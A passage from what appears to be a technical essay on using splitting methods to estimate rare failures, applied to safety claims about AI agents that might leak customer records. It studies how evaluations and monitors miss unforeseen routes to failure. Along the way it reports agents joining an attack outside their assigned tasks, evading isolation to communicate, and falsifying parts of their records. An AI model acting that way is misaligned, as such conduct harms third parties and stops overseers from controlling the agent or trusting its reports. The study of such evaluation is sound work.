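A function that meets both parts of the condition is called a subsolution. The condition limits how many copies the program can make of a trajectory, based on how unlikely its last move was. If one trajectory in 1,000 gets from x to y, the program may make up to about 1,000 copies on the way. Dean and Dupuis show that, loosely speaking, the number of replicas grows exponentially with n if and only if the score breaks this condition.

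The two queues in series that Glasserman and colleagues simulated are a clear example. Suppose again that one customer arrives per minute, the first server handles two per minute and the second three, and failure means 20 customers in each queue. If the score is the length of the shorter queue, the number of copies grows by a factor of 6 for each customer added to that queue, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ in total. In the first stage of the main route to failure, the first queue grows to about 30 while the second stays empty, so the score stays at zero and no copies are made. All 4 × 10¹⁵ are made in the second stage, which succeeds about once in 3.4 million attempts. That is about a billion times more copies than the condition allows.

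Under Dean and Dupuis's score, the number of copies doubles with each customer added to the first queue and triples with each one added to the second. Copies therefore increase by a factor of about a billion over the first stage and about 3.4 million over the second, in line with the difficulty of each stage. Dean and Dupuis tested the score with 20,000 runs for each queue length, and also tried a version with 5 per cent less credit throughout. The table gives the results and standard errors for the case with the slow first server.

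| Length of both queues at failure | Exact probability | Estimate with full credit | Estimate with 5% less credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.64 × 10⁻⁸ | (9.50 ± 0.26) × 10⁻⁸ | (10.3 ± 0.32) × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 | 1.60 × 10⁻¹⁵ | (1.56 ± 0.06) × 10⁻¹⁵ | (1.52 ± 0.08) × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 30 | 2.64 × 10⁻²³ | (2.68 ± 0.13) × 10⁻²³ | (2.32 ± 0.20) × 10⁻²³ |

These results improve greatly on those of Glasserman and colleagues. At a length of 30, the version with less credit took 67 seconds instead of 468. Its standard error was larger, but it needed only about a third of the computing time to reach the same precision.

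Meeting the condition does not guarantee that splitting will find every route. A score that never triggers copying meets it, but splitting is then plain sampling. For good efficiency, S at the starting state must also equal the true cost of reaching failure from there. To verify the condition, the analyst must know the lowest-cost path between any two states. An analyst unaware of a low-cost path will overestimate J and may approve a score that breaks the condition.

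With fixed levels, very rapid growth in the number of replicas is a practical sign that the score misses the main route to failure. Adaptive multilevel splitting (AMS) keeps the number of replicas constant, so this check cannot be used with it.

### An order of use by cost

The table shows how much computation each check takes in the worked example and how likely it is to expose the hidden route. Computation is measured in units of one ordinary run, again assuming that a continuation takes a tenth as much as a whole trajectory.

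| Check | Extra cost in runs | Chance of exposing the hidden route |
|---|---|---|
| Record routes, ancestors and the largest estimates in the ten existing runs | 0 | 10% |
| Ten runs with a second score that rises along the hidden route | 0.2 | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 plain trajectories | 1 | 33% |
| One run with 100,000 starts and 100 copies per entry | 2 | 63% |
| 750,000 plain trajectories | 7.4 | 95% |
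| Ten more runs with the same score | 10 | 10% |

The records come first because they need no further simulation, and the program should keep them from the first run. Planted failures come next. With fixed levels, the analyst can add them to runs that are already planned, and they show how rare an entry can be and still be detected in that number of runs.

A second score adds little computing time but takes thought to choose, and its near-certain success in the table assumes that it happens to reward the hidden route. A second score that also fails to reward that route would do no better than ten more runs with the first. The analyst should therefore choose scores based on different ideas, such as distance from the start and closeness to failure, and check how each one changes along every known route.

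Plain trajectories and runs with more starts take more computation, but they require no guess about where the hidden route lies. Plain trajectories are also the only check in the table that gives an upper bound without assumptions about the routes. A learned score usually comes last because it needs data from the earlier steps and many new simulations. If any step reveals a new route, the analyst should build a score that rewards it and repeat the checks that need less computation, since the new score may also miss a route.

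## What a low estimate can support in a safety claim about an agent

A developer may use splitting to support a claim about an AI agent, for example that it leaks customer records in at most one task in 100,000. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Here, a trajectory is one task, from the first instruction to the last action.

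### An agent that leaks data

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its software, and failure means that customer records leave the company. The testers expect that an agent leaking records would first find the database credentials, then open a connection to an outside server and then send a file. Their score counts the steps completed, from 0 to 3. A monitor checks all outgoing data and raises the score to 4 if it finds customer records, whatever the agent did beforehand. Every failure therefore scores above the last level, and the estimate is correct on average.

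The agent can also leak records without reaching any milestone. While investigating a crash, it copies part of a log into an ordinary bug report on a public website, and the excerpt happens to contain customer records. The score stays at 0 until the agent posts the report, then jumps to 4. The following numbers are illustrative.

| | Expected route | Bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and their probabilities | Finds credentials (5%), opens an outside connection (5%), sends a file (10%), file contains customer records (4%) | Opens a log that contains customer records (1%), copies them into a report (1%) |
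| Score just before the leak | 3 | 0 |
| Probability of a leak per task | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |

Suppose also that no trajectory combines the two routes. An AMS run with 100 replicas simulates 100 whole trajectories and about 280 branches. It does not branch along the route to a bug report, so it finds that route only if one of the 100 starting trajectories takes it, which happens in 1 per cent of runs. The other 99 per cent give an average estimate of about 10⁻⁵, although the true probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A run that does contain the bug report gives an estimate of about 0.01. If the testers do ten runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that no run finds the bug report.

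### What carries over from the classical results

Splitting gives estimates that are correct on average, but most of them can still be too low. The proofs of both results apply beyond queues and molecules, to any system whose next step depends only on its current state, provided the program can restart the system from that state.

Some evidence suggests that agents can meet the second condition. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) tested customer-service agents in simulated airline, retail and telecom systems. Before each message from the simulated customer, their program saves the conversation, the states of the agent and its tools, and the random seed. It can then return to any of these points and continue with a different message. For splitting, the program would have to give each copy a new seed in place of the saved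 one.

With 12 trajectories per task, branching raised the number of failures found per 100,000 tokens from 13.6 to 16.2. These counts do not give a failure probability, because the program chooses the customer message that differs most from the original. Without this preference, branching still found more failures per token than whole conversations did, but the number of tasks with at least one failure fell from 78 to 75. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but one would expect a fall if branches from the same conversation tend to fail in the same way.

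A program cannot save and restore the live internet, so testers using splitting must replace outside services with simulations. The test then includes a route to failure through a real service only if the simulation reproduces that route.

We can still only guess how many routes to failure agents have and how unevenly a typical score treats them, so the figures for the two-route particle may not apply to agents. The apparent bias might be worse for agents, because they can combine many tools in many orders, or milder, because different routes often share a necessary step.

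In the example, every leak requires the agent to handle customer records. If the first milestone also counted opening a log that contains these records, the chance that a single run finds the bug-report route would rise from 1 per cent to about 13 per cent. But testers are unlikely to make this change unless they have already thought of leaks through logs.

### Failures by routes that evaluators had not scored

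The closest experimental evidence comes from tests of agents' ability to solve tasks, rather than of their failures. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined a method that divides a task into milestones, measures the success rate at each and multiplies the rates. The paper compared the method's estimates with the results of 100 whole attempts at each of ten tasks, mostly using GPT-4o.

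Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks with a natural order of steps, which should have favoured the method. When they counted an attempt as successful only if the agent had completed every milestone in order, the measured success rate was within the method's 97.5 per cent confidence interval for nine of the tasks. When they counted any attempt with the right final answer, it was within the interval for only three, and the estimates were consistently too low. Only the definition of success had changed, so the agents must have solved some tasks without following the milestones.

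The error is a true bias because the method never counts solutions that skip a milestone. The success rates were high enough to measure with 100 attempts, so the experiment provides no evidence about rare routes. An earlier version of the milestone method starts each stage from one human-written solution. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the estimate from such a solution as a lower bound that could be many orders of magnitude below the true success rate.

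Reports from 2026 show that agents also cause harm in ways their evaluators had not anticipated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an attack on the company Hugging Face that was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different model, used internally, that produced "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber security test.

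These cases show that unforeseen routes exist, but not how probable they are in general. Even AISI's count covers only one task, and Scientific American reports that the runs involved seven models and that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. The unsanctioned actions were common enough to appear in 122 ordinary runs, but a route that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would probably not have appeared.

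### What an evaluation budget can detect

Published costs give a rough idea of how many trajectories testers can afford. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports median costs from $0.18 to $3.26 per task, depending on the benchmark, and up to $32 for the most expensive combination of model and software. In *Video2World* (2026), where coding agents build interactive simulations from videos, one attempt cost about $14 with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5, about $6 with GPT-6 Astra, and less than $2 on average with smaller models. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) reports about 15,000 attempts, each limited to $1.50.

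Suppose the testers have $50,000, slightly more than the cost of the 242 benchmark runs in Ndzomga's data. In Nakash and colleagues' airline tests, a branch used roughly three-quarters as many tokens as a whole conversation. If the same is true here, a splitting run with 100 whole trajectories and 280 branches costs as much as 310 whole trajectories. The table shows what the testers could do by spending the whole budget on one method.

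| Cost per trajectory | Plain trajectories | Chance that they include a leak by the expected route | Chance that they include a leak by bug report | Splitting runs | Chance that these include a leak by bug report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.18 | 278,000 | 94% | Nearly 100% | 896 | Nearly 100% |
| $1.50 | 33,000 | 28% | 96% | 107 | 66% |
| $3.26 | 15,300 | 14% | 78% | 49 | 39% |
| $6 | 8,300 | 8% | 57% | 26 | 23% |
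| $14 | 3,600 | 4% | 30% | 11 | 10% |

At $6 per trajectory, plain sampling has a 95 per cent chance of finding a route to failure only if that route causes a failure in at least one task in 2,800. If the score never rises before the failure, 26 splitting runs have the same chance of finding the route only if it causes a failure in at least one task in about 870. At $14 per trajectory, the limits are about one in 1,200 for plain sampling and one in 370 for splitting.

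Judging the trajectories can add a lot to the cost. METR spent roughly $400,000 in API credits on its investigation, which covered about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. That incident was unusually complex. An automatic monitor for marked customer records would cost much less, but it may also detect fewer kinds of leak.

Stopping trajectories early saves money. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts an agent's result before the agent finishes. On three benchmarks, it greatly reduces the number of steps while largely preserving success rates and rankings. This would be risky in a search for rare failures, because a predictor trained without examples of leaks through bug reports may stop a trajectory before the agent writes the report.

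### Wording the claim

A high estimate is evidence of danger, because an unbiased estimate is rarely far above the true probability (by Markov's inequality) and any leak in the runs shows that at least one route to failure exists. The exact value may still be unreliable. If one of ten runs contains the bug report, the average estimate is about 0.001, nine times the true probability.

A low estimate supports only the claim that the probability of failure by the routes the score follows is about p. Plain trajectories add a weaker upper bound on the probability of failure by any route.

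Suppose the testers divide the $50,000 between the two methods, at $6 per trajectory. They can afford 13 splitting runs and 4,300 plain trajectories. With the starting replicas of the runs, that makes 5,600 whole trajectories in total. There is a 54 per cent chance that none of these contains a leak. In that case, the testers could write:

> In the simulated environment, the agent leaks customer records by finding credentials, opening an outside connection and sending a file in an estimated 1 in 100,000 tasks (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.4 to 1.6 in 100,000). No leak of any kind occurred in 5,600 whole trajectories, so the total probability of a leak is below 1 in 1,800 with 95 per cent confidence. These tests do not rule out other routes with a combined probability of up to about 1 in 1,800.

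In this example, all three sentences are correct, even though the testers do not know about the bug report. The shorter claim, "the agent leaks records in 1 task in 100,000", would be too low by a factor of 11. It would imply 10 leaks over a million tasks, but the true average is 110 and the upper bound corresponds to more than 500.

The upper bound should come first if the main concern is a catastrophic failure. Parulekar and Liu note that cautious auditors of catastrophic risk may prefer methods that overestimate it, and an estimate that misses a route to failure is too low.

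The testers should also declare the assumptions behind the claim:

- The tasks, tools and trajectory lengths match those in deployment. OpenAI recommends the same for evaluations in general. A test of 50-step tasks gives no upper bound for an agent that works for 5,000 steps.
- The monitor detects every leak. Agents may interfere with the evidence: METR found that they had falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.
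- The trajectories are independent. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. If trajectories influence one another, 5,600 of them do not count as 5,600 separate trials.
- Restored copies behave like uninterrupted trajectories.
- The replicas reached each milestone in the states from which a leak is most likely. Otherwise, the estimate can be too low even for the expected route, as it was for the queues with a slow first server.
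- The claim includes every run and every score the testers tried, even runs with surprisingly high estimates.

The upper bound does not depend on the restarts or on the states at each milestone, so it is the safer part of the claim, though it is much less precise.

### What an incomplete estimate is still good for

Splitting can measure failures that are too rare to find by plain sampling on the same budget. At $6 per trajectory, spending $50,000 on plain sampling has a 92 per cent chance of producing no leak by the expected route. For the same money, 26 splitting runs would estimate the probability of that route with a standard error of about 19 per cent. The difference is larger for rarer failures. Plain sampling would need three billion trajectories, costing $18 billion, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion failure at least once. Yang and colleagues point out that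 even such a rare failure could occur many times if more than a billion people were running agents.

The runs also produce examples of failure. Yang and colleagues note that a search for rare events may reveal concrete ways a model can fail, which developers can then try to prevent. OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations, and says that better results on these led to safer behaviour in deployment. This is a company's account of its own product, but it suggests that fixing known routes to failure is useful even if others remain unknown.

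After such a fix, however, the same score is a poor measure of the remaining risk. If the developer makes the expected route 100 times less likely, the usual estimate falls by 99 per cent, but the total probability of a leak falls by only 9 per cent because nearly all the leaks already came from bug reports.

### When a ranking survives a missed route

Testers may only want to know which of two agents is safer. If the score misses the same route in both, the errors may cancel out, but this depends on how the missed risk differs between the agents. Let s_A and s_B be the probabilities of failure by the routes the score follows, and h_A and h_B the probabilities by the routes it misses. The estimates rank agent A as safer if s_A is less than s_B. This ranking is correct if

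h_A − h_B < s_B − s_A

In words, any extra risk missed in A must be smaller than A's advantage on the scored routes. In the following cases, s_A is 10⁻⁶ and s_B is 10⁻⁵, so A looks ten times safer than B.

| Missed routes | h_A | h_B | Total for A | Total for B | Is A safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in both agents | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.10 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes, but only by 8% |
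| Ten times as likely as the scored routes | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes, by a factor of ten |
| Twice as likely in A as in B | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 2.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.10 × 10⁻⁴ | No |

The missed risk might be proportional to the scored risk if both risks depend on the same trait, such as how carefully an agent handles private data. The missed risk might be the same for both agents if they differ only in a safeguard on the expected route, such as a filter on outside connections. The ranking could reverse if agent A's developer had trained it to avoid the milestones and the training also made it write longer bug reports. A ranking is therefore least reliable when a developer has used the score to improve one of the agents.

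Ndzomga's results seem to support using incomplete tests to rank agents. Across eight benchmarks, subsets of the tasks predicted the ranking of agents well, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 0.96 under five ways of testing the prediction. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable. Results on any two tasks were only weakly related, with average correlations from 0.03 to 0.30 depending on the benchmark, so the rankings probably held because each subset averaged over many tasks. A score that follows one route to failure and misses another does not benefit from such averaging. Ndzomga also recommends keeping only tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of attempts solve, which would exclude any test of a rare failure.

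Højmark and colleagues found that consistently low estimates can also rank tasks poorly. In another method they tested, a human expert chooses the agent's next action from a list that starts with the one the model considers most likely. If the expert chooses action number i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i+1)). This factor is at most one half, even if nearly every action on the list would have worked, so a task with ten easy steps gets an estimate of at most about 0.1 per cent. The estimates were too low for every task and correlated only weakly with the true success rates, which suggests that the size of the error varied from task to task.

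Testers could rank the two agents without assuming anything about missed routes by showing that A's total failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, B's probability of failing by the scored route. This would take about 300,000 plain trajectories of A without a failure, which would cost $1.8 million at $6 each. Testers with a smaller budget should claim only that A is less likely than B to leak records by finding credentials, opening an outside connection and sending a file.
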